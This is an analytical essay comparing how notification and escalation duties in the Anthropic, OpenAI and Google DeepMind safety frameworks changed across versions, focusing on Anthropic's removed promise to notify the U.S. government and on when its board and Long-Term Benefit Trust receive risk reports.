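# How duties to escalate and notify changed across versions of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind safety frameworks

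## The three frameworks and the people they promise to inform

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Such risks come from models that could, for example, help a small group make a biological weapon or take over most of the work of AI research. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed that December with its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, published its Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) in May 2024.

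The three frameworks work in roughly the same way. The developer lists capabilities that would make a model dangerous, tests for them as its models improve, and ties each one to safeguards. Some safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Others limit what users can get the model to do. The frameworks also require the developer to notify certain people when a test result comes close to a threshold or when someone breaks the policy, and occasionally to get their permission before continuing.

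The frameworks use different names for their thresholds, and the names refer to different kinds of things. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are sets of safeguards, numbered in order of increasing strictness. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the term also covered models in the first version of the policy, so older documents may mention "an ASL-3 model". Anthropic now uses ASLs only for the protections on existing models. For future models, it prefers to specify what sort of safety argument a developer should be able to make.

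Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), by contrast, are levels of ability. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, define a CCL as the minimum capability a model needs to play a role in causing severe harm. Version 3.1 of the framework also sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each CCL. Rijo (2026) explains in *Google raises security to level 2+* that a model at this threshold may reach the CCL before its next scheduled assessment. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability could open new routes and needs adequate safeguards during development as well. Reaching any of these levels can be a trigger, an event that makes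 a duty to inform apply.

### Policies their authors can rewrite

All three frameworks began as voluntary policies. Anthropic still calls the RSP a "voluntary framework", and OpenAI calls its own a "living document". Dragan and her co-authors introduced the FSF as exploratory and expected it to change a good deal. There are decent reasons for this, since the science of testing models was and still is immature. But it also means that a company can later amend a promise to inform someone without asking anybody outside.

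Anthropic binds itself to a procedure for amendments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy) propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees. Anthropic then has to publish the new text by the day it takes effect and log the differences, which makes changes easier to find but doesn't prevent them.

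The dates below are the ones on which each RSP version took effect, and for the other two frameworks the dates of publication.

| Framework | Version | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, RSP | 1.0 | September 19, 2023 |
| | 2.0 | October 15, 2024 |
| | 2.1 | March 31, 2025 |
| | 2.2 | May 14, 2025 |
| | 3.0 | February 24, 2026 |
| | 3.1 | April 2, 2026 |
| | 3.2 | April 29, 2026 |
| | 3.3 | May 26, 2026 |
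| | 3.4 | July 8, 2026 |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Beta | December 2023 |
| | 2 | April 15, 2025 |
| Google DeepMind, FSF | 1.0 | May 17, 2024 |
| | 2.0 | February 4, 2025 |
| | 3.0 | September 22, 2025 |
| | 3.1 | April 17, 2026 |

Version numbers are a poor guide to how much changed. In its public list of versions, Anthropic (2026) describes 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite, while 2.2 amended a single footnote. Five of the nine RSP versions came out in less than five months in 2026. Google DeepMind revises its framework more slowly, and Rijo found that version 3.1 was still the newest on its list in late September 2026.

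*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act among the laws that drew on these frameworks. So a company may now be legally required to do some of what it once only promised. Anthropic uses separate documents to address legal requirements that go beyond the RSP.

### Why tell anyone?

Evidence that a model is dangerous usually appears first inside the company that built it. At Anthropic, staff experts draft the Risk Report, a periodic published assessment of its models' risks, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. These people know more about the model than anyone else, but they work for a company that earns its money by releasing models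 and whose rivals may release first.

Anthropic acknowledges that risk-reduction work "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". ABC News's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) makes the related point that the company's stock market listing brings new pressure to deliver profits. Test results are often ambiguous, and even someone acting in good faith has a strong incentive to choose the reassuring interpretation after months of work on a model, with a launch date approaching. A duty to inform gives the same evidence to someone with less to gain from that interpretation.

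Notifying outsiders has drawbacks. They may not know enough to judge the evidence, and some of the evidence is dangerous to spread, which is one reason Anthropic gives for redacting its public reports. A recipient is most useful when it has some independence, enough expertise to understand what it is told, and a means of acting on it. None of the recipients fully has all three.

### The recipients and their powers

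The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), a post Anthropic has had since the first RSP, is the recipient closest to decisions on developing and releasing models. The RSO receives reports of possible breaches and oversees how the company carries out the policy, but also interprets it, proposes changes to it, reviews major contracts against it and approves those decisions. The RSO therefore has a lot of power to act on a warning, but works closely with the people it may concern.

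Anthropic's board ranks higher, with a board's ordinary authority over the chief executive, but it includes insiders. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, lists who held its seven seats in early October, before the listing. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, held one and had the deciding vote in a tie, so a report to the board about one of his decisions would go partly to him. Daniela Amodei, the president, held another, and preferred shareholders elected a third director. The other four seats belonged to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which had left one empty.

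This is why the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) matters as a recipient in its own right. Anthropic designed it to keep its trustees free of any financial interest in the company, according to the company's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. A special class of stock with no economic value lets the trustees elect and remove directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explained that they could at first choose one director out of five and that the number was due to rise in stages to a majority. By October 2026 the trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust, Richard Fontaine of the Center for a New American Security, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and the astrophysicist Chris Stubbs. A fifth seat was vacant, Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard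 astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*.

If the trustees dislike what they read in a Risk Report, they can advise the company's leaders against its plans or ask for a review by outside experts. Their main power is over the board, and changing directors is a slow way to respond to a model that is about to ship. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed ahead of the listing, confirms that the LTBT generally elects a majority of directors, but it also gives a company formed by the co-founders 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that founders and employees acting together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The agreement that governs the trust is not public, as loops notes, so outsiders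 cannot check all the terms of its power.

OpenAI instead splits the work between its leadership and its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a team of internal safety leaders from across the company. The SAG reads one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards, then judges how much risk remains. It can recommend release, more testing or stronger protections. The SAG sees the evidence early, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, so the SAG cannot stop anything by itself.

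The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of OpenAI's board, has that power. OpenAI announced its formation in May 2024. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, written ahead of the Paris AI summit of February 2025, describes the SSC as overseeing major releases, with authority to delay one until safety concerns are resolved.

Google DeepMind relies on internal councils, which can bring in senior people from outside the team that built a model but lack the financial separation that Anthropic's trustees have. Google DeepMind's public overview page lists the versions of the FSF but names none of the councils, so readers have to consult the framework itself to learn who is informed of what.

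Ordinary staff are recipients too. They cannot veto a release, but they can object, report a breach or resign, and they often understand the evidence better than a director does. Anthropic relies on them to check what it redacts from its Risk Report. Many employees see the unredacted version and can object if the public version leaves out too much for an outsider to judge the report.

Governments, by contrast, see little of the evidence unless a company provides it or a law compels its disclosure, but they can act on the whole industry. Anthropic argues that one developer pausing alone could leave the world less safe, because the companies with the weakest protections would then set the pace. If that is right, a warning kept inside one company does not reach the governments that could slow the others down.

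### Hearing afterwards, hearing beforehand, and having to agree

A recipient's options also depend on when the news arrives and whether the company needs an answer. In a hypothetical case, a developer's testers find on Monday that a new model gives real help with making a nerve agent. The chief executive thinks the filters are good enough and plans to release the model on Thursday.

Suppose a company plans to release a model on Thursday. If the board hears on Friday, it can demand an explanation, order the model's withdrawal or look for a new chief executive, but the public has already had the model for a day. If it hears on Tuesday, it can argue, call in an expert or threaten any of those steps before the release, but the model still goes out if the directors are busy or can't decide. If the chief executive needs the board's approval, the same inaction prevents the release, and the board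 has a reason to keep asking for evidence until it is satisfied.

Anthropic's current policy contains both ends of this range, from notification after a decision to required approval. Ordinarily the chief executive and the RSO approve a Risk Report, then promptly share it and their decisions with the board and the LTBT. But the board and the LTBT must both approve the report when the case for going ahead leans heavily on marginal risk analysis, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other developers' models already create. Their approval applies to the report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months rather than with each new model.

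Consultation falls between notification and approval. The board consults the LTBT before changing the RSP but may proceed despite its objections. OpenAI's SAG is in much the same position when it advises the leadership. The SSC's power to delay a release resembles an approval right but is weaker in one respect, because a release can proceed unless the committee steps in. The committee can do so only if it hears about the release in time, so its power to delay depends on the duty to notify it.

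To escalate is to pass something up to a person with more authority, for information or for a decision. The SAG's recommendation to OpenAI's leadership is an escalation. So is an Anthropic employee's complaint about the RSO, which under the current policy must go to at least one board member. A letter to a government agency is a notification but not an escalation, because the agency is outside the company's chain of command. One event can trigger several of these duties, which can differ in strength. For example, when Anthropic confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it "will" promptly notify the board and "may" notify the public.

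## How to compare a duty across versions, worked through on Anthropic's promise to tell the U.S. government

The difference between "will notify" and "may notify" is one word in a long document, and a revision can easily change it. A reader who wants to know whether a new version keeps an old promise has to find the relevant sentence in both texts and compare the two closely. The job has five steps:

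1. Get the full text of both versions, along with any redline (a copy that marks every insertion and deletion).
2. Break each clause about informing someone into six parts: who tells, who is told, the trigger, the timing, the content and the strength of the verb.
3. Match each clause in the old version to its closest counterpart in the new one.
4. Classify the result as kept, added, removed, softened, strengthened or moved.
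5. Look for a stated reason.

The announcement comes fifth, although it is much easier to read than the policy, because it covers only the changes that the developer chose to discuss. Someone who reads it first will probably look for those changes and miss the others.

Anthropic's promise to notify the U.S. government is a good practice case. It was one sentence long and lasted about sixteen months before Anthropic dropped it in a rewrite without mentioning the removal.

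### Taking the promise apart

Section 7.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 2.2 (2025), covered transparency and external input. Under the heading "U.S. Government notice", Anthropic promised that it "will notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" whenever a model "requires stronger protections than the ASL-2 Standard". ASL-2 was the baseline for safeguards on all of the company's models.

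Several of the six parts are loosely specified. The clause gave the duty to Anthropic as a whole and not to a particular person, although the same version made the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for notifying the board about serious breaches of the policy. The recipient could be any "relevant" entity, so Anthropic could pick the agency, and one agency was enough. The clause set no deadline and didn't specify what the notice had to contain, so a two-line email sent months after a model's release would arguably have satisfied it.

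The verb, however, was "will," a promise to act and as firm as these policies get. "Aim to" and "strive to" are promises only to try, "expect to" is a forecast, and "may" is no commitment at all. Anthropic sometimes combines the weaker forms. In a footnote to the same section, it wrote that it "currently" expected that it would "likely" share certain details with the government, which is a very weak commitment.

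The trigger is the hardest part to compare, because its meaning depends on definitions elsewhere in the document. Under version 2.2, Anthropic tested whether a new model fell well short of a list of dangerous capabilities. If the company could not show this, it had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold and apply the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. The glossary described ASL-3 as required when Anthropic could not certify a model as suitable for ASL-2. So a model could "require" stronger safeguards because Anthropic was unsure about it, even if the company had not found it dangerous.

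Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article in Obsolete, reported that the company called this a "precautionary and provisional action". Anthropic had not determined whether the model needed the safeguards, but couldn't rule it out. Going by the glossary, that was enough to trigger the duty to tell the U.S. government, though whether Anthropic did so is a separate question.

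The trigger also did not depend on release, so a model that Anthropic had trained but not released could require ASL-3 safeguards just as a released one could. This is the most valuable feature of the clause and the hardest to find in the later versions.

### Matching and classifying

Once a clause is in six parts, the classification mostly follows from comparing them.

| Result | What the comparison shows |
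| --- | --- |
| Kept | All six parts have the same meaning in both versions |
| Added | The new version has a duty with no counterpart in the old one |
| Removed | The old version has a duty with no counterpart in the new one |
| Softened | The duty remains, with a weaker verb, a later deadline, a narrower trigger, less content or fewer recipients |
| Strengthened | The duty remains, and one of those parts has changed in the opposite direction |
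| Moved | The same duty now stands in another section or another document |

Some changes fit two rows. If a new version gives a duty a firm deadline but narrows its trigger, the entry should read "strengthened in timing, softened in trigger", since a single averaged rating would hide both changes. When the recipient and the trigger have both changed, it is safer to record one removal and one addition, because the original recipient no longer hears about the event.

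A comparison should start with each promise in the old version and look for its counterpart in the new one, because someone who reads only the new version can't tell that a promise is missing. Most of the eleven numbered items in the governance and transparency section of version 2.2 have a counterpart in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026). The item on employee agreements is the same word for word (kept). Internal feedback on risk assessments now appears among the procedures for Risk Reports (moved). Anthropic used to promise that it "will solicit input" from outside experts when it assessed a model, and it now "will usually" seek feedback from them (softened), although version 3.0 also adds a formal outside review for some reports.

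Two of the eleven items have no counterpart in the new text. One was a promise to write internal procedures for emergencies, such as a security incident involving model weights, and to run exercises to practise them. The other was the promise to notify the U.S. government.

### When the promise first appeared

The earlier versions show that the promise Anthropic deleted was not one of its founding promises.

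Anthropic's first RSP, from September 2023, contains no such clause. A search of that document for "US government" finds a remark that the AI Safety Levels imitate the government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. Two passages that this search misses come closer. In one, Anthropic wrote that it might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for instance if a rogue state were about to cause a catastrophe with AI, but only after consulting "governmental authorities". In the other, it promised to work with law enforcement or national security authorities on the most serious attempts to misuse a model. Neither passage would have required Anthropic to tell a government that its own model had become more dangerous.

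The notice first appeared in version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, with the same wording as in 2.2. The evidence for version 2.1 is indirect but good. According to Anthropic's update log, 2.2 changed only a footnote, so the notice must already have been in 2.1. Anthropic therefore added the duty in October 2024, kept it through two revisions and removed it on February 24, 2026.

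Anthropic's changelog entry for version 2.0 doesn't mention the addition of the notice either, though its paragraph on "procedural commitments" covers the officer's expanded duties, outside expert input and a new public web page. Anthropic introduced the entry as a description of the most notable changes, so the omission doesn't make it false. But a reader who relied on the changelogs alone would never have learned that the duty existed.

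### What happened to the trigger

None of the seven governance commitments in version 3.0 involves notifying a government. Version 3.4, the July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), does not restore the promise to tell the U.S. government.

One possible explanation is that the clause no longer made sense once Anthropic stopped defining future safeguards by ASL, whose fixed lists of controls it had come to find "overly rigid". The new policy lacks the appendix that defined the ASL-2 Standard, so if Anthropic had copied the old sentence unchanged, nothing in the document would have determined which models required more than ASL-2. The clause would have meant very little, although a word search would still have found it.

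The trigger therefore needs its own check, even when the wording of the duty hasn't changed. By editing a definition elsewhere in the document, a developer can unintentionally leave a promise with no practical effect.

But Anthropic could have kept the notice under the new structure by attaching it to the first threshold in version 3.0. In version 2.2, one of the capabilities that required ASL-3 safeguards was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The version 3.0 threshold has almost the same description but omits radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic already has to discuss in each Risk Report whether it believes it has crossed the listed thresholds, so promising to notify an agency whenever it believes it has would have required no new testing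 or definitions.

A rewritten duty to notify might still have covered less than the old one. GovAI pointed out that version 2.2 had two thresholds for AI that does AI research, and version 3.0 kept only the more demanding one. The lower threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and a model that reached it needed ASL-3 security. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this lower threshold, but admitted that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence. A duty tied to the new list would not have required notice about AI research ability until models could dramatically speed up AI progress.

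### The promises that stand nearby

Before recording a duty as removed, it is worth checking whether another clause now covers it. In version 3.0, the closest substitutes are promises to share recommendations about biological threats with policymakers and to report on the company's own advocacy. Both remain in version 3.4.

| Part | Notice to the government (2.0 to 2.2) | Recommendations on biological threats (3.0 and 3.4) | Report on advocacy (3.0 and 3.4) |
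| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who tells | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who is told | A relevant U.S. Government entity | Policymakers, in no particular country | Readers of the Risk Report |
| Trigger | A model requires more than the ASL-2 Standard | AI could help skilled teams make novel chemical or biological weapons | Industry-wide risk is high, and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk analysis |
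| Timing | None given | None given | In a Risk Report, due every three to six months |
| Content | None given | The most worrying threat pathways, with advice on early detection and response | Steps taken to raise public awareness and encourage regulation |
| Verb | "will" | "will", in a column that summarizes other commitments | "will" |

The recommendations to policymakers would be more useful to a health ministry than a bare notice that some model needs ASL-3 safeguards. They would also come later, because the threshold is higher. The capability has to extend beyond helping people with a science degree to new kinds of weapons that could cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. The recommendations also concern the threat in general, so Anthropic could share them in full without telling anyone that a particular model had crossed the threshold.

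There is also some doubt about how firm this promise is. In the policy, it appears only in a table column headed as the company's plan, and Anthropic explains in a footnote that the column summarizes commitments from elsewhere and adds no separate plans. The promise therefore presumably comes from the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments".

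The duty to report on advocacy has a clearer precedent in version 2.2, where a footnote dealt with the possibility that a rival would reach a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic wrote that it might then lower its own safeguards, and that if it did, it would "invest significantly in making a case to the U.S. government" for regulation. GovAI traced this footnote to the emergency clause in the first RSP, which version 2.0 had broadened. Under version 3.0, Anthropic has to describe its advocacy, and it could comply by reporting that it had done very little. That is a weaker duty for a company that wants regulation, but the description is public, so outsiders can see whether the effort was serious. The duty also applies when Anthropic has not lowered any safeguard.

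A second footnote in 2.2 covered models that Anthropic did not release. The company normally published summaries of its risk assessments when it released a model. If it held a model back for further training or limited use, it expected to "likely instead share evaluation details" with a U.S. agency. Version 3.0 has a firmer rule, but for informing the public. Within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significant risks beyond those of its public models, Anthropic must publish a discussion of how that model affects its risk analysis. By the rule above, this counts as a removal and an addition, because the government lost a likely source of detail and the public gained a right to hear by a fixed date. Publication doesn't fully replace what the government lost, because Anthropic may redact anything that could help someone cause harm, and an agency with the right clearances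 could have read those passages.

A third footnote described a plan to share a confidential list of worrying weapons-related capabilities with bodies such as AI Safety Institutes, which several governments set up to test advanced models. Version 3.0 has no equivalent plan.

By version 3.4, Anthropic had also narrowed the rule on internal models. The rule now covers only models that pose new risks from misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals its developers did not intend) or from automating research. Suppose Anthropic trains a model that gives far more help with making a pathogen than anything it has released, and uses it only internally while it works on safeguards. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to notify a U.S. agency, and version 3.0 required it to publish a discussion within 30 days. Version 3.4 requires neither if the model poses no new risk from misalignment or automating research,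 so Anthropic need not tell anyone outside the company about the model until release, unless a statute requires a report.

So the comparison should list the notice to the U.S. government as "removed", because the later promises involve different recipients, occasions and information. The duty may still exist outside the RSP, since Anthropic handles legal requirements in separate documents, but that would be a different kind of promise with its own text to compare.

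### Looking for a reason

Anthropic published a long explanation of version 3.0 on the day it took effect. The post does not mention the notice to the U.S. government, although it discusses governments at length. Anthropic had hoped that its capability thresholds would become moments of agreement. On reaching one, it would adopt the safeguards itself and use its evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act.

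According to Anthropic, this mostly failed, partly because the test results were too ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that it was high. Longer studies didn't settle the matter, partly because stronger models had arrived by the time the studies finished. The political climate had also turned toward competitiveness and growth, and safety was getting little traction at the federal level.

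Anthropic does not justify the deletion by arguing that a notice to an agency accomplishes little. A sympathetic reader could defend it that way, on the grounds that crossing a threshold no longer proves much and Washington isn't very interested, but the company's other statements point the opposite way. It remained convinced that effective government engagement was "both necessary and achievable". If pausing alone does not work, as the company argues, governments have more need to know what developers find. A second set of experts might also help interpret an ambiguous result.

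GovAI made a related criticism of the rewrite as a whole. It argued that if the core problem is collective action, Anthropic should by its own logic push harder for regulation, and that its efforts seemed to fall short of this. GovAI acknowledged that the political environment made this difficult.

A limited search found no outside comment on the removal of the notice, though there may well be some. GovAI's comparison records that Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear risks from the policy, again without explanation, but it does not list the removal of the notice. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had abandoned many previous commitments, and singled out the commitment not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous.

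That commitment also dominated the early comments on the forum LessWrong under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), an essay by Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's work on the new version. Readers argued over whether the company had ever bound itself to pause. One commenter offered what may be the best available account of the overall direction. The commenter wrote that the original policies were supposed to work by turning into regulation, and that since this had become very unlikely, version 3.0 relied on transparency instead. Replacing a private notice to an agency with public Risk Reports fits that account, but it is still an outsider's inference about this clause, and Anthropic has not confirmed it.

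### Why the deletion was easy to miss

In mid-2026, Anthropic's public list of versions offered redlines for 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0, the version that changed the most. A redline of a complete rewrite would be hard to use, because comparison software looks for matching passages. When a company reorganizes a whole document, the software marks nearly all the old text as deleted and nearly all the new text as added, so one lost sentence on page 13 does not stand out. A reader with no useful redline can instead list every sentence in the old version that promises to tell somebody something, then look for each item in the new text. Searching for several words helps, because "government" may have become "authorities", "policymakers" or "regulators".

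Anthropic promised in version 2.2 to record "any differences" between versions in the changelog. Its two-sentence entry for version 3.0 only calls the update a comprehensive rewrite and links to the announcement for a summary. The announcement leaves out the notice to the U.S. government, so Anthropic did not record this difference in either place. Taken literally, that falls short of the promise. Anthropic could fairly reply that both texts are public and that an itemized list of changes to a rewritten document would run to many pages. But an entry for each deleted commitment would have been short, and Anthropic has written detailed entries elsewhere. Its changelog for version 3.4 explains five separate changes, including how several outside reviewers may divide a report between them, and also mentions the typo corrections.

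The introduction to version 3.0 may also have reassured readers. In it, Anthropic describes the governance commitments as "similar to those in our previous RSP", which is accurate for most of them.

Critics can fall into this trap too, as an earlier dispute shows. In the first RSP, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before it trained models that needed ASL-3, the level below. When Claude Opus 4 came out, Obsolete reported that the company had quietly dropped this promise. The web page's summary of version 2.1 mentioned a new commitment to reconsider the thresholds whenever safeguards went up a level, but not the old commitment it replaced. In the changelog inside the policy document, however, Anthropic wrote that it had decided not to keep the old promise because capability thresholds do not naturally come in neat levels. Obsolete later updated its article to make clear that a redline linked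 from the same web page discussed the change.

Anthropic also objected that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had covered warning-sign tests as well as thresholds, and that the tests were still missing. This disagreement is about content, one of the six parts, and splitting the clause into those parts would have revealed it at the start. The episode also suggests that anyone who wants to accuse a company of a silent change should check the web summary, the changelog inside the document and the redline, because the company may describe the same edit differently in each.

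Neither the changelog nor the announcement mentions the government notice, and there is no redline. It is therefore fair to say that Anthropic removed the clause without stating a reason. Calling the removal secret would go too far, because Anthropic left every old version online, where anyone can find the clause.

### How much warning a new version gives

Anthropic's rule on publishing changes is also a notification duty, and it went through the same rewrite. In the first RSP, Anthropic promised to note any updates in the document "before they are implemented". In versions 2.0 and 2.2, it made nearly the same promise, to update the public text "before any changes take effect". In versions 3.0 and 3.4, it promised to share a new version "prior to or on its effective date".

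Five of the six parts stayed the same: Anthropic still tells the public, the trigger is still a change to the policy, the content is still the new text and a record of the differences, and the verb is still "will". The timing moved from before the effective date to no later than that date, which softens the duty.

The practical loss is modest because the old rule set no minimum interval. Anthropic could have posted a new version at 11 p.m. and put it into effect at midnight. But the old wording did require Anthropic to publish a change before it took effect, and a critic could have argued that the gap should be long enough to be useful. The new wording plainly allows Anthropic to publish a change and put it into effect at the same moment.

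Anthropic announced version 3.0 on February 24, 2026, and it took effect the same day. Version 2.2's stricter rule applied until then, so Anthropic complied only if it posted the text before the new policy took effect that day. Either way, nobody outside the company had a realistic chance to notice that the promise to the U.S. government was missing and ask Anthropic to restore it before it lapsed.

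## Anthropic: what the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust are told, and when

Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) should have seen version 3.0 before it was published, unlike outsiders, because the board has to approve any change to the RSP and consult the trust about it. Version 2.2 required the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) to inform both bodies of a decision to release a major new model before acting on it. Version 3.0 allowed them to do so afterwards. Although this loosened the duty to notify both bodies, the trust also gained new powers in 2026.

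### How the board came to hear in advance

In the first RSP, Anthropic promised to share its evaluation results promptly with the board and the trust. The promise did not cover decisions, and Anthropic did not tie it to a release.

Before version 2.0, Anthropic's board had to approve evaluations in advance. Anthropic explains in its changelog that it dropped this requirement because its most accurate tests changed too often for advance approval to be practical. Reviewing its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that it had replaced the placeholder tasks in its test of model autonomy with tests it considered stronger, without amending the policy. The old text could be read as requiring an amendment, which would have needed the board's approval. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* lists the lack of clarity about how to record such changes among the year's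 procedural issues.

In October 2024 the board gave up its say over the tests and in return was told earlier what Anthropic planned to do with the results. This was not obviously a good trade. A board that approves a test in advance helps decide what will count as a warning before anyone knows the results. After version 2.0, staff designed the tests and wrote the argument about what the results meant. The chief executive, who has strong reasons to want a launch, was one of the two people who judged that argument.

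Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contains the last form of this process. Anthropic first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had tested in full. This meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms) or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar work. If neither applied and the Responsible Scaling Officer did not ask for more testing, Anthropic stopped there and did not have to report to the board or the trust.

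If the model did qualify, staff tested it in full. If the results supported it, they wrote a Capability Report arguing that the model was still well short of the thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The chief executive and the RSO decided whether the argument was good enough and whether to release the model. If they chose to go ahead, they had to share their decision, the report, the internal feedback and any external feedback with the board and the trust "before moving forward".

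When staff could not make that case, the model needed ASL-3 safeguards, and staff had to write a Safeguards Report arguing that those were in place. The rule for sharing this report was nearly the same as for Capability Reports, but it covered decisions to proceed with "deployment and training" rather than deployment alone. Neither rule applied to a decision not to proceed, so the chief executive and the RSO could have shelved a model without telling the board why. This is a small gap, though a board might well want to know that staff had been worried about a model.

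The rule for interim measures was looser. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic could not put in place immediately, the chief executive and the RSO could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers, handing certain topics to a weaker model or storing the weights on an isolated network. They had to share this plan with the board and the trust, but the policy set no deadline. Even under version 2.2, then, both bodies could have learned of the interim measures only after Anthropic had begun relying on them for a model it could not show to be safe under its ordinary safeguards.

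### A report tied to the calendar

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced both kinds of report with the Risk Report. The chief executive and the RSO still make the final decision, but they now share the decision with the board and the trust "promptly" after approving the report. This timing is closer to the first RSP's than to the previous version's.

| Versions | What both bodies receive | When |
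| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | Evaluation results | Promptly |
| 2.0 to 2.2 | The decision, the Capability or Safeguards Report, internal feedback and any external feedback | Before Anthropic moves forward |
| 3.0 and 3.1 | The decision, the Risk Report and internal feedback | Promptly after the chief executive and the RSO approve the report |
| 3.2 to 3.4 | The same, plus regular briefings for the LTBT | The same, with no set interval for the briefings |

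The package also includes less. Comments from outside experts still go to the chief executive and the RSO, but Anthropic no longer promises to pass them on to the board and the trust. The package still includes internal criticism, but the requirement is weaker. Version 3.0 required "separate internal reviewers" to comment on each report. By version 3.4, Anthropic promised only to solicit comprehensive internal feedback and had dropped the word "separate". The change probably dates from version 3.1, where Anthropic mentions, without giving details, that it had revised how it uses this feedback. A director with little technical background needs that criticism more than anything else in the package, because it shows where the report may be wrong.

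The biggest difference is what triggers the duty to share documents with the board and the trust. A Capability Report covered a particular model, whereas a Risk Report comes out every three to six months, regardless of what Anthropic releases in between. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those in the latest report, it must publish a discussion of how the new model affects the analysis, for instance in the system card (the technical document that accompanies a release). The duty to share covers only Risk Reports, so it doesn't extend to this discussion.

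Suppose Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on January 1, then releases a much stronger model, and publishes the next report on June 30, about as late as the policy allows.

| Date | What happens | Duty under version 2.2 | Duty under version 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 10 | Testing ends | Staff write a Capability or Safeguards Report | Staff prepare a public discussion of the model's risks |
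| February 15 | The chief executive and the RSO decide to release | They share the decision, the report and the feedback with the board and the LTBT | None toward the board or the LTBT |
| February 20 | Anthropic releases the model | Both bodies already have the papers | Anthropic publishes the discussion |
| Late June | The chief executive and the RSO approve the next Risk Report | No equivalent | They promptly share the report and the internal feedback with both bodies |

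In this example, the board and the trust get the internal criticism about four months after Anthropic releases the model publicly. Version 3.4 allows a longer wait, because a Risk Report now has to cover only the models that exist on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. If the coverage date were June 1 and Anthropic released the model on June 5, the June 30 report could leave it out. The next report might not come until the end of December, almost seven months after the release. Anthropic made the change because it wanted thorough reports and did not want to rework them at short notice.

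These are worst cases under the written rules. Anthropic's directors are very unlikely to first learn of a flagship model from the press, and the chief executive is free to send them everything in advance. But the RSP no longer commits Anthropic to giving directors the papers before a launch.

### What was early notice worth without a veto?

I think the board lost more than a little, even though neither body could veto a release under version 2.2. The board's authority over the chief executive does not come from the RSP. A majority of directors can tell the chief executive to wait, and this is much easier before a launch than after it, when customers have built products on the model and withdrawing it would attract press coverage. Some harms are also permanent, since a user who has obtained working instructions for a pathogen still has them after Anthropic takes the model down.

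Losing early notice mattered less to the trust, because replacing directors was always too slow to stop a launch. The main use of early notice to trustees may have been that it gave them time to call a director they had elected and ask questions.

The old rule also had the useful side effect of making Anthropic finish writing the report before going ahead, because it had to share the report first. The company still has to publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but the internal criticism can come later.

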